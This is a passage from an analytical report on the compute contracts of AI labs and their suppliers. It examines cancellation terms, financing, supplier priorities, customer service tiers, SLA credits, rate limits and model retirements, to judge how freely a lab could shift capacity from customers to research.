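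Broadcom has also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent. Anthropic can pay Broadcom with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is 9% a year in normal conditions and 13% during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, and that it is added to the debt. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash for other uses.

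This financing could make it easier for Anthropic to take capacity back from customers. It covers about a third of a $125.2 billion TPU lease, so Anthropic could use some of those chips for research, earn nothing from them for a while, and still pay the rent. But Anthropic could not rely on this money in a crisis, because the defaults that make the rent due immediately would also limit its use of the notes.

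### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic increasingly wants its racks in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it under its Anthropic Direct programme. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". This means it commits to a building first and chooses the chips closer to the opening date. The first of these facilities began operating this year.

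Anthropic names Fluidstack, a data-centre company, as one of its partners. Epoch AI examined five sites, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, where Fluidstack is the intermediary between Anthropic and the building's owner. At Lake Mariner, for example, subsidiaries of the developer TeraWulf borrow money, construct the buildings and own them. Fluidstack leases the finished space for ten years, with options to extend, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services. If Fluidstack stopped paying its rent, Google could take over the lease.

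Anthropic sometimes leases directly from the developer. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease between Anthropic and a TeraWulf subsidiary for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery starting in late 2027.

The main conflict of interest in Anthropic's cloud contracts is that the suppliers also need chips for themselves. A dedicated building removes that conflict. Fluidstack has no competing model to train, and the site has no other tenants whose needs could come first. Fluidstack is a contractor that keeps the machines running, so Anthropic should be able to decide on its own to switch them from serving customers to research.

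In return for this control, Anthropic makes longer commitments. Some of the power and data-centre arrangements last 20 years, require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. The chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic may be paying for the same building and power plant through four generations of chips.

Anthropic Direct matters more to later withdrawals of capacity than to one this winter, because most of the leases had not started by the end of September and cloud companies still supply most of the machines that Anthropic uses.

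### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth about $730 billion by AIStockWire's count, even more than Anthropic, but outsiders know much less about their terms. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the figures come from its own announcements and from what its suppliers tell their investors.

| Supplier | Approximate value | Known cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | None disclosed |
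| Microsoft | $250 billion | None disclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | None disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | OpenAI can cancel part |

The Oracle contract is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and the commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The Amazon figure of $138 billion is AIStockWire's $248 billion total for Amazon across the two labs, minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. It is probably right, because it brings the contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon to $688 billion, the amount for which AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms.

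These sources don't establish whether OpenAI can exit its contracts, whether the contracts have true-ups, or whether the totals are minimums or limits on what OpenAI may buy. By contrast, AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

Suppliers' disclosures are a poor substitute for the contracts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named the relationship in only four of eighteen cases. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, but its 300-page prospectus does not mention Akamai, so a supplier's quarterly report could easily omit a single clause about permitted uses.

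OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what its suppliers allow than its contracts are. It rents virtually all of its computing and spends about half of its compute budget on research and development, so its suppliers must allow research on a large part of what they rent to it. In 2025 about 81% of its cost of revenue, and close to half of its total costs, went to Microsoft, so a ban on research across Microsoft's machines would have been very hard for OpenAI to accept. The spending doesn't rule out restrictions on particular machines, such as those a supplier provided cheaply to support a joint product.

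### Does any known term forbid research use?

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which probably spends at least half of its compute budget on research and rents almost all of its compute. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also told investors it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool", meaning that one part can substitute for another. That description would be misleading if the contracts reserved large parts of the pool for inference. When Anthropic (2026) announced more TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom in April, it said the capacity would power its frontier models and serve customers, but did not assign separate capacity to each purpose.

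The closest thing to a known restriction on use comes from the same TPU deal. Broadcom told US regulators that Anthropic's access to about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial performance", in the words of Particle.news' *Broadcom Signs 2031 Google TPU Deal, To Enable 3.5GW for Anthropic*. That is about two and a half times the capacity Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025. The condition doesn't appear to stop Anthropic from using the chips for research. But if taking capacity back from customers hurt sales badly enough, Anthropic might lose its claim on chips it had not yet received. There is no public definition of "commercial performance", so it is hard to judge how far sales could fall before Broadcom could object.

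Other kinds of limit would matter less:

- **Location.** Leased racks are collateral for the investors who paid for them, so the leases probably restrict where Anthropic can take them. Engineers can reassign the racks to research without moving them.

- **Chip type.** Money that Anthropic has committed to Amazon has to be spent with Amazon, which mainly supplies its own Trainium chips. If researchers wanted Nvidia chips instead, Anthropic could not redirect the Amazon money to buy them. It could move customers' requests onto Trainium and free Nvidia chips elsewhere, which its scheduling software seems designed to do.

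- **Resale.** A supplier might forbid Anthropic to rent the machines to another company. This would not affect a withdrawal, because Anthropic would be using the machines itself.

The unpublished contract text could still contain more restrictive terms. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, and Rijo's inventory of them includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for cloud computing. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including the price per group of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's financing, and the amounts of capacity that trigger the release of Amazon's financing.

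US rules let a company black out information only if it treats the information as private or confidential and considers it immaterial, meaning that a reasonable investor would not find it important. Anthropic could hardly consider a ban on research across a large part of its fleet immaterial, so the redacted parts of the chip lease are unlikely to contain one. The inference is weaker for the cloud contracts because Anthropic did not file them, but it would still have had to warn investors about any restriction that threatened its main business plan.

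A general ban on research use is therefore very unlikely, with perhaps a 3% chance that any given one of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft includes one. Narrower restrictions are much more plausible, especially on the machines that Microsoft provides for Claude in Foundry. A supplier might also require notice or consent before Anthropic makes a large change in how it uses the supplier's network or power. Such restrictions could delay part of a withdrawal or exclude some machines from it, but they would leave most of the fleet available.

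### Does a fixed bill free the lab or tie it down?

If the contracts let Anthropic choose what to run, taking capacity back from customers adds nothing to its bill and gives the suppliers no grounds to demand a true-up. But Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so it probably has few idle machines to give to researchers and would lose sales on nearly every machine it took from customers.

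Anthropic needs those sales to pay its suppliers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. In the year from 30 September, $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due. If withdrawing capacity from customers cost it a fifth of its revenue, it would have about $13.6 billion a year less to meet the same commitments. Its savings could cover that gap for some time.

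Minimum-spend commitments add little to the initial cost of withdrawing capacity from customers, but they increase the financial risk if the withdrawal fails. A lab that rented the same machines by the month would also lose revenue when it moved them to research, and it would also keep paying rent. But if the research disappointed and the customers did not return, that lab could hand back the machines it no longer needed, while Anthropic would owe Google until 2033 and Amazon until 2036.

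Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. If growth is closer to the middle of its forecasts, Anthropic could give up some revenue and still pay its bills. However, it has signed most of its commitments since then and may have become less cautious.

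Suppliers can collect the minimums whether or not a lab withdraws capacity from its customers, but those with a stake in the lab could still gain or lose from a withdrawal. Amazon holds notes that convert into about 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, which were worth $152.8 billion at the November offering price, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. Amazon could lose more on its stake than it would collect under the contract if investors took a withdrawal as a sign that Anthropic was abandoning its business, but it could gain if they thought Anthropic was about to pull ahead of its rivals.

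Amazon probably could not use its shares to block a decision by Anthropic to take capacity back from customers, because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting stock. It would have more influence as a supplier. Anthropic will want more chips than it has contracted for. If a cloud company disliked how Anthropic had treated their shared customers, it could charge more for the next block of capacity or offer it to OpenAI first.

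## Are companies that own their data centres freer to take capacity back?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their computing, so their suppliers' terms affect what they can do with it. A company with its own data centres does not need a supplier's consent to change what a machine does. But most large owners of AI chips also rent some of them out under contract, so their freedom to take capacity back depends mainly on how much of it they have promised to other companies.

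### Meta has few outside customers

Of the large owners, Meta is the freest to take capacity back. It uses most of its chips for its own products, so moving those chips to research would break few contracts with outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, though some were probably not running yet. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's computing went to frontier AI and the other half to recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook.

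Meta could give its researchers the chips that run its recommendation systems without anyone else's permission, because people who use its free apps have no contract that guarantees good recommendations. But Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, and if recommendations got worse, people would spend less time in its apps and see fewer advertisements. Meta would lose revenue, much as Anthropic would if it stopped serving Claude.

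Meta seems to take this cost seriously. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting researchers in 2025, he promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI thinks Meta may have shifted some of its own chips towards frontier AI as a result. Although few outside contracts limited how Meta could reassign its own machines, it also signed large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which made it a cloud customer too.

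### Google gives its researchers first call

Google owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents machines to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The other half goes to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, and to other uses such as recommender systems.

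In an interview published on 20 October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's research and frontier models get computing capacity first, and that Google then plans for its other businesses. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A longer Chinese account of the interview, 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, reports that he called having enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable, and said that Google Cloud is giving up revenue for it at any given moment.

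So Google already has a policy of putting research ahead of some sales. Pichai did not say how many chips or how much revenue this involves. He said Google Cloud's plans take existing commitments into account, and he did not describe Google taking machines from customers who had already paid for them.

Those commitments are large. Google Cloud's backlog, or remaining performance obligations, is contracted revenue it has yet to earn by delivering service. The backlog was $514 billion at the end of June, and *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜* (王, 2026) puts it at 3.7 trillion yuan, or about $550 billion, at the end of September. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). At that pace, it would need about four and a half years to deliver everything in the backlog. Anthropic's minimum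 commitment probably accounts for around a fifth of the total. The backlog also includes storage, software and ordinary computing, so it does not show what share of Google's AI chips is under contract.

Google can favour research without breaking any of these contracts by giving DeepMind new chips before promising them to anyone else. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and a fleet growing at that rate gains about a third of its size every three months. Giving researchers three months of new chips would therefore add as much research compute as taking back a third of the machines already installed. But Google has probably promised many of its future chips too, since Pichai said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027.

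Google can also serve customers with rented machines while its researchers use its own chips. Over the past year it leased short-term capacity from other companies to help some of its cloud customers. It also rents chips from SpaceX, although it is not clear which part of Google uses them. Google is profitable enough to pay a high price for replacement machines, as long as someone has them available to rent.

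Google sells some of its chips to customers as complete TPU systems, and it can't reassign a machine it has sold.

### Microsoft's own products come before Azure

On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, described similar priorities. She said that new AI chips went first to meet growing demand for Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research and product development, and that Azure's customers got what remained. Azure grew by 39%, but Hood said it would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. This shows that Microsoft was giving up cloud sales, but not how many, because Hood did not say how far above 40% growth would have been.

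Like Google, Microsoft has already promised customers a lot of future service. Its commercial remaining performance obligations were $625 billion at the time of the call, about 45% of it owed to OpenAI, and it has since added Anthropic's contract. Microsoft can fairly easily put its own researchers ahead of new Azure business, but it would have to break a contract to take back machines that OpenAI or Anthropic had already reserved.

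Microsoft could more easily take back the machines on which it runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers, because it already schedules the work on them. It could give some of these chips to its own model team without OpenAI's agreement, limited mainly by its obligations to the Azure customers using them. At the end of 2025 this pool may have held about 435,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's upper bound is about twice that. It is hard to say how much this would add to Microsoft's research, because Epoch AI does not know how much computing Microsoft's own frontier work uses.

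Microsoft is also a tenant, because it rents part of its fleet from smaller cloud companies.

### SpaceX rents its machines to a rival

SpaceX acquired xAI, the lab that develops the Grok models, in February 2026. Three months later it rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of its two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI kept running on the other site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

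SpaceX had an unusual reason to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with latency (delays in moving data) and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so the site was worth less to xAI than its size suggests.

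SpaceX published the first financial terms of its agreements with Anthropic on 20 May, in the prospectus for its share sale. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX delivered the machines. The capacity now included part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

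Eight days later SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a different account on X. He wrote that the deal was "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*, he said SpaceX might take the computing back if capacity became "super tight". Basenor's *Elon Clarifies SpaceX-Anthropic Compute Deal* reports that he also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but there is no sign that the contract includes this promise.

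In June SpaceX amended its prospectus to specify that the 90-day right began after an initial three-month period. That probably explains Musk's figure, because three months plus 90 days' notice makes about 180 days, the shortest time the agreements could last. Read literally, though, his post described 180 days followed by another 90.

The companies then enlarged the deal several times. By late September the maximum was $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. Anthropic's October prospectus put the maximum at $120.5 billion and gave new notice terms. The table compares the successive accounts. Its June and October rows use dates that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) worked out in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

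| Account | Payments | First date for notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month, nearly $45 billion in all | Any time | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's post, 28 May | No figure | After 180 days, read literally | About February 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | $1.25 billion a month, nearly $45 billion in all | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
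| Anthropic's prospectus, October | About $3.1 billion a month from December, up to $120.5 billion in all | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The October terms now apply. A filing of 10 November repeats them, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither company can cancel. Under Anthropic's summary, either party may cancel "upon 90 days' advance written notice" following the non-cancellable periods, but it is unclear when that notice can be given. Cape Fear Advisors takes the wording to mean the 90 days cannot start until those periods end. It might also allow a company to give notice before then, in which case notice given in early December could end the first agreement in early March, about a month sooner.

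The end date is also unclear. At $3.1 billion a month, $120.5 billion would last into the second half of 2029, so either the agreements now run beyond May 2029 or Anthropic may not spend the full amount.

### Would SpaceX take the chips back?

SpaceX has told US regulators that it could manage without Anthropic as a customer. On 29 May, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX should publish its agreements with Anthropic in full, as companies must when their business depends substantially on a contract. SpaceX replied on 1 June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. This argument kept the contracts private, so SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence. Its prospectus gives less cause for concern about a sudden withdrawal, because it said SpaceX had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its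 tenants, as quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

SpaceX would now find the rent much harder to give up. Anthropic is reportedly the unnamed "Customer B" that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, up from 19.5% in the second. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, notes that SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit in the same quarter. If Anthropic pays the full $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue stays level, about half of SpaceX's revenue will come from Anthropic.

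SpaceX could replace some of that rent by finding another tenant, but it would lose the income if it used the chips to train Grok. Musk would have to decide that faster research was worth more than that income, just as Anthropic's leaders would if they considered taking capacity from their own customers. He has an advantage over them because SpaceX owns the machines and has income from rockets and satellite internet, so it could use the chips without paying rent on them.

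SpaceX could also threaten to cancel to raise the rent. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing became scarcer, SpaceX could give notice and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk answered that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap. Anthropic has told investors that it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to give up the SpaceX machines first.

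Anthropic is more likely to face higher rent than to lose the capacity. There is perhaps a 10% chance that SpaceX gives notice on either agreement during 2027 mainly to use the machines for its own models. The chance is low because half its revenue is a lot for SpaceX to lose, and Colossus 1 has already proved awkward for xAI. The chance would rise if Musk came to believe that a few months of faster research would decide the AI race.

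Google is in a similar position when it rents capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice from 2027. IT之家 describes the exit terms as similar to Anthropic's, which suggests that SpaceX can leave too. But the chips Google rents from SpaceX are equivalent to only about 6% of what Google owned at the end of 2025, so losing them would be much less serious.

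### When a supplier takes capacity from a rival lab

A supplier that has its own AI lab might take chips from a rival and give them to its own researchers. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. It added that they might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which could help them compete, Forlini reports. A supplier can see roughly how much a lab depends on it, and so how much taking capacity back would hurt the lab.

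Anthropic depends heavily on SpaceX. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, and Customer B paid SpaceX almost exactly the same amount. If, at short-term prices, a dollar spent with SpaceX buys a third to a half as much computing as a dollar spent elsewhere, SpaceX supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the computing Anthropic paid for in those three months. Ninety days would be very little time to replace it, since Anthropic usually signs contracts for new capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

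Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer more protection because they last into the 2030s. The terms on which these suppliers may cancel are not public, but a customer would be unlikely to promise years of minimum payments if the supplier could stop delivering at any time. If Google cancelled, it would also lose Anthropic's minimum payments, which average $16.5 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue at its current pace. All three suppliers have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so an abrupt withdrawal would reduce the value of their stakes and disrupt some of their own work.

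A supplier can also favour its own lab more quietly, by delivering a rival's machines late, keeping the newest chips for itself, or declining to sell the rival more. If Microsoft delivers a block of capacity late, Anthropic has the right to cancel it, but that would only save Anthropic money, not give it any chips. Google's rule that DeepMind gets priority makes such treatment likely whenever chips are short, even if nobody at Google intends to harm Anthropic.

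Google and Amazon could more easily take back the machines they use to run Claude for their own cloud customers, because they already schedule the work on those machines. Much would depend on whether Anthropic's contracts guarantee those services a certain amount of capacity, and those terms are not public.

Leases arranged through Broadcom are safer for Anthropic, because the company that owns the racks has no researchers who need them for their own work. OpenAI has similar protection in its largest known contract, because the supplier, Oracle, has no frontier lab. OpenAI is more exposed to Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models.

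If a supplier took chips from Anthropic, Anthropic would have to decide whose capacity to cut. It manages its computing as a single pool, so it could spread the loss across customers and researchers or protect one group by cutting the other's share more. If its leaders thought research mattered most, they could keep the researchers' share intact and tighten customers' limits. Customers would then lose service much as they would if Anthropic had taken the capacity for its own research, even though a competitor's research would gain the chips.

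## What are customers promised, and what do they get if the service falls short?

Even if a lab controls its machines and its suppliers do not object, it may still owe service to the customers using them. Most customers have a weak claim, because they can send requests but the lab has not promised to answer any particular number. A smaller group has paid for a set amount of processing, and the largest companies negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private.

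The table ranks six kinds of customer from the weakest claim to the strongest. The pay-as-you-go row describes Anthropic's terms, and the others describe OpenAI's.

| Customer | Volume | Speed | Availability | Model version and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | No minimum | No promise | No promise | No fixed version; advance notice if the service closes |
| Subscriber | No minimum in the general terms | No promise | No promise | As for free users, plus a refund of unused prepayment |
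| Pay-as-you-go developer | A maximum but no minimum | No promise | Best effort | 60 days' notice before a model retires; 30 days' notice before the contract ends |
| Priority customer | No minimum | Faster than standard, but guaranteed only in some enterprise contracts | No general promise | No promise that future models will be included |
| Buyer of reserved throughput | A set number of tokens a minute | A stated minimum for each model | 99.9% | One named version, for at least 30 days |
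| Enterprise with a negotiated contract | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | Service for the agreed term; 30 days' notice of non-renewal |

### Free users and subscribers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, offer ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of uninterrupted service. OpenAI can close a service if it gives advance notice (the terms don't say how much) and refunds any prepaid, unused amount. Free users would therefore get no refund if OpenAI closed the free version of ChatGPT. A subscriber who had paid $20 for a month and lost the service halfway through would get about $10 back.

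OpenAI could also free some chips by lowering the usage caps on a paid plan while charging the same price. Its general terms do not guarantee any number of messages, so it could do this unless it had promised that plan a specific amount. OpenAI must give 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription price or changes the terms in a way that materially harms users, but a lower cap arguably requires no notice because it changes the service rather than the terms. Subscribers can cancel, though OpenAI does not normally refund the current month.

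### Developers who pay as they go

Businesses that buy Claude directly get it "as available" under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the standard service as "best-effort availability", which means Anthropic tries to answer every request but does not commit to a specific availability percentage.

This group probably includes some large customers. Under the standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a company can spend up to $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year, before it has to arrange its limits with an account team. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million. A few very large accounts probably raise that average, so most of the 11,900 likely spend well under $2.4 million and could be using the standard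 limits. Some will have negotiated a contract anyway, for instance to get a discount.

Developers who build on preview or beta services have even less protection. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI does not promise that these services will be generally available or uninterrupted.

### Paying for priority or reserved capacity

Priority customers pay more per token for faster answers, a service OpenAI sells as Fast mode. The *Fast mode FAQ* states that OpenAI doesn't guarantee speed for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 and older models, some enterprise customers may get credits when OpenAI misses its speed target. An OpenAI employee wrote in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA* that such guarantees typically go to larger customers who work with the sales team.

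Priority moves a customer forward in the queue but doesn't set the number of chips serving it. If OpenAI gave some of those chips to its researchers, priority customers would probably notice later than everyone else. They could still notice, because OpenAI may handle some Fast mode requests at standard speed when the service is performing poorly and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly.

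Reserved throughput entitles a customer to a specific quantity. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells a set number of tokens a minute on one fixed version of a model, for at least 30 days. GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day for each 50,000 tokens a minute, so a million tokens a minute would cost $15,000 a day, or $450,000 for the minimum period. OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime and a median request speed above 50 tokens a second in 99% of five-minute periods.

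Even reserved capacity is guaranteed only for short periods. After the first invoice period, additional Scale Tier units renew daily, which gives a customer little assurance about next year. On Bedrock, AWS sells reserved capacity for one or three months at a time. Requests above the reserved amount go to the standard service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). A company that reserved enough for a normal day but not for its busiest hours would therefore have a strong claim to capacity for most of its work, but only a standard customer's claim for the rest.

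Anthropic used to sell something similar, called Priority Tier, for terms of one to twelve months. It put Priority Tier customers' requests ahead of all others and aimed for 99.5% uptime. Anthropic has stopped selling new commitments, and the existing ones do not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Unless Anthropic renews them, they should all expire within a year of the final sale. Customers who want guaranteed capacity for the newest Claude models directly from Anthropic presumably now have to negotiate for it.

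### How a service-level agreement works

A service level agreement (SLA) sets a level of service and a remedy if the provider misses it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) is a useful example because Bedrock offers both Claude and OpenAI's models. AWS commits to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available in each region 99.9% of the time each month.

AWS measures availability by dividing the month into five-minute intervals. For each interval, it calculates the percentage of a customer's requests that did not fail with error code 500, which indicates a server fault. It then averages these percentages. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of complete downtime.

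The service credit for Amazon Bedrock is 10% of the month's Bedrock charges in the affected region if availability there falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%. In a 30-day month, a complete outage would have to last more than 7.2 hours to trigger the 25% credit and more than 36 hours to trigger the 100% credit.

Suppose a company normally spends $4,000 a day on Bedrock in one region, or $120,000 in a 30-day month. It pays only for requests that AWS answers, and its software keeps sending requests throughout any outage.

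| Length of complete outage | Availability | Charges for the month | Credit rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 99.91% | $119,889 | None | None |
| 6 hours | 99.17% | $119,000 | 10% | $11,900 |
| 24 hours | 96.67% | $116,000 | 25% | $29,000 |
| 3 days | 90% | $108,000 | 100% | $108,000 |
| 15 days | 50% | $60,000 | 100% | $60,000 |
| 30 days | 0% | $0 | 100% | $0 |

After a three-day outage, the company receives a credit for everything it paid that month, which is a serious penalty for an accident. But the credit shrinks as the outage gets longer, because it is a percentage of a falling bill. If AWS stopped serving the company for three calendar months, the company would owe nothing and receive no credit for those months. This SLA therefore discourages short outages much more than a long withdrawal. A customer that had paid a fixed fee for reserved capacity would do better,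 because AWS would still have a charge to credit.

The company can use the credit only to reduce later Bedrock bills, so the credit may be worthless if the company has moved to another supplier. To claim it, the company must open a support case by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. It must list the availability of every five-minute interval that fell below 100% and supply logs of the failed requests. Intervals in which it sent no requests count as fully available, so a company that turned off its software during an outage would weaken its claim.

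Unless the customer's main contract says otherwise, a credit is the "sole and exclusive remedy" for a failure to provide Bedrock. The law of damages would determine whether such a clause could be enforced after a deliberate withdrawal of the service.

### Do refused requests count as downtime?

AWS does not count requests it refuses under a rate limit as downtime. It counts only error code 500, and the usual web code for too many requests is 429. If AWS halved a customer's quota and then refused half of its requests, the customer's measured availability could still be 100%. The customer would then be entitled to no credit, although AWS can choose to give one.

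An overloaded server often returns code 503 instead. Read literally, the SLA does not count those failures either, but AWS may intend to count every code that starts with 5.

Removing a model probably does not count as downtime, because the calculation covers only models available on Bedrock. So AWS could withdraw capacity by lowering quotas or removing a model and owe customers less than if the same machines had broken down.

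AWS's 99.5% uptime target for reserved capacity is lower than the 99.9% in its general SLA, even though customers pay extra to reserve. The two numbers may measure different things. AWS describes the 99.5% as uptime "for model response", which could include failures caused by a shortage of capacity. If so, the lower number may be the more useful promise, but AWS calls it a target, and customers may not get a credit if AWS misses it.

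Customers need their own logs to measure how available a service was to them. OpenAI notes on a status page, *Investigating unexpected usage limit resets*, that its availability figures combine all tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' availability may differ. A lab could therefore cut service to one group without changing the overall figure much.

The phrase "service credit" can also mislead OpenAI's customers. In OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), it means a balance customers can spend on OpenAI's services, including money they have paid in advance. A customer can have these credits without having an SLA.

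### Changing the rate limits

Anthropic could take capacity back from most of its API customers without missing a promised service level. It describes its rate limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", and neither its rate-limit rules nor its commercial terms set a notice period for lowering them.

A customer in Anthropic's highest standard tier can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4 million input tokens a minute, not counting text that Anthropic has already stored for reuse. In the lowest of the three main tiers, the limit is 500,000. Anthropic could apply the lower limit to everybody and still provide the service as described.

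This would free fewer chips than you might expect from the numbers. A customer that uses 400,000 tokens a minute would be unaffected, while one that uses 4 million would lose seven-eighths of its service. The capacity would come almost entirely from the heaviest users, who bring in the most revenue and are the most likely to have a negotiated limit.

Anthropic also has a less disruptive tool in its ramp limits, which cap how fast a customer's usage can grow. Each minute, a customer can go only a fixed step above its recent peak. By shrinking that step, Anthropic could hold customers closer to their present usage while it gave newly delivered chips to researchers, as Google can do for DeepMind.

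OpenAI's enterprise customers may be better protected. The May 2025 version of the *OpenAI Services Agreement*, OpenAI's standard business contract, defines usage limits as those in the customer's order form or in the product documentation. OpenAI can edit its documentation at any time, but the order form takes precedence over everything else in the contract. A company therefore has a real claim to a specific number of tokens a minute if that number is in its signed order form, but very little claim if it relies on a number from the website.

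### Retiring a model

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", so it already takes capacity away from customers who use the retired models. So far, that capacity has gone to newer models, which other customers can use.

Customers used to get much longer notice. In autumn 2024, customers were promised on an earlier version of the same page at least six months' notice for all but the oldest models, plus a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. Users of Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in 2025. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving users exactly 60 days' notice.

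Anthropic now publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, but labels these dates "tentative". The date for Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. Anthropic has shortened the notice period once and could presumably do so again, although customers who had planned around the published dates would be angry.

Retiring a model frees less capacity than it appears to, because most customers move to a newer model and keep sending requests. The lab gains mainly when the old model has few users. Some machines must keep that model loaded even when few requests arrive, and moving its remaining users to a busier model lets the lab use those machines fully.

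The 60 days also guarantee only that the model will remain available. Anthropic could keep Opus 4.5 running until 22 January on a fraction of the machines that run it now, with lower usage limits for everyone.

The published dates apply to the services Anthropic operates, including Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions they run.

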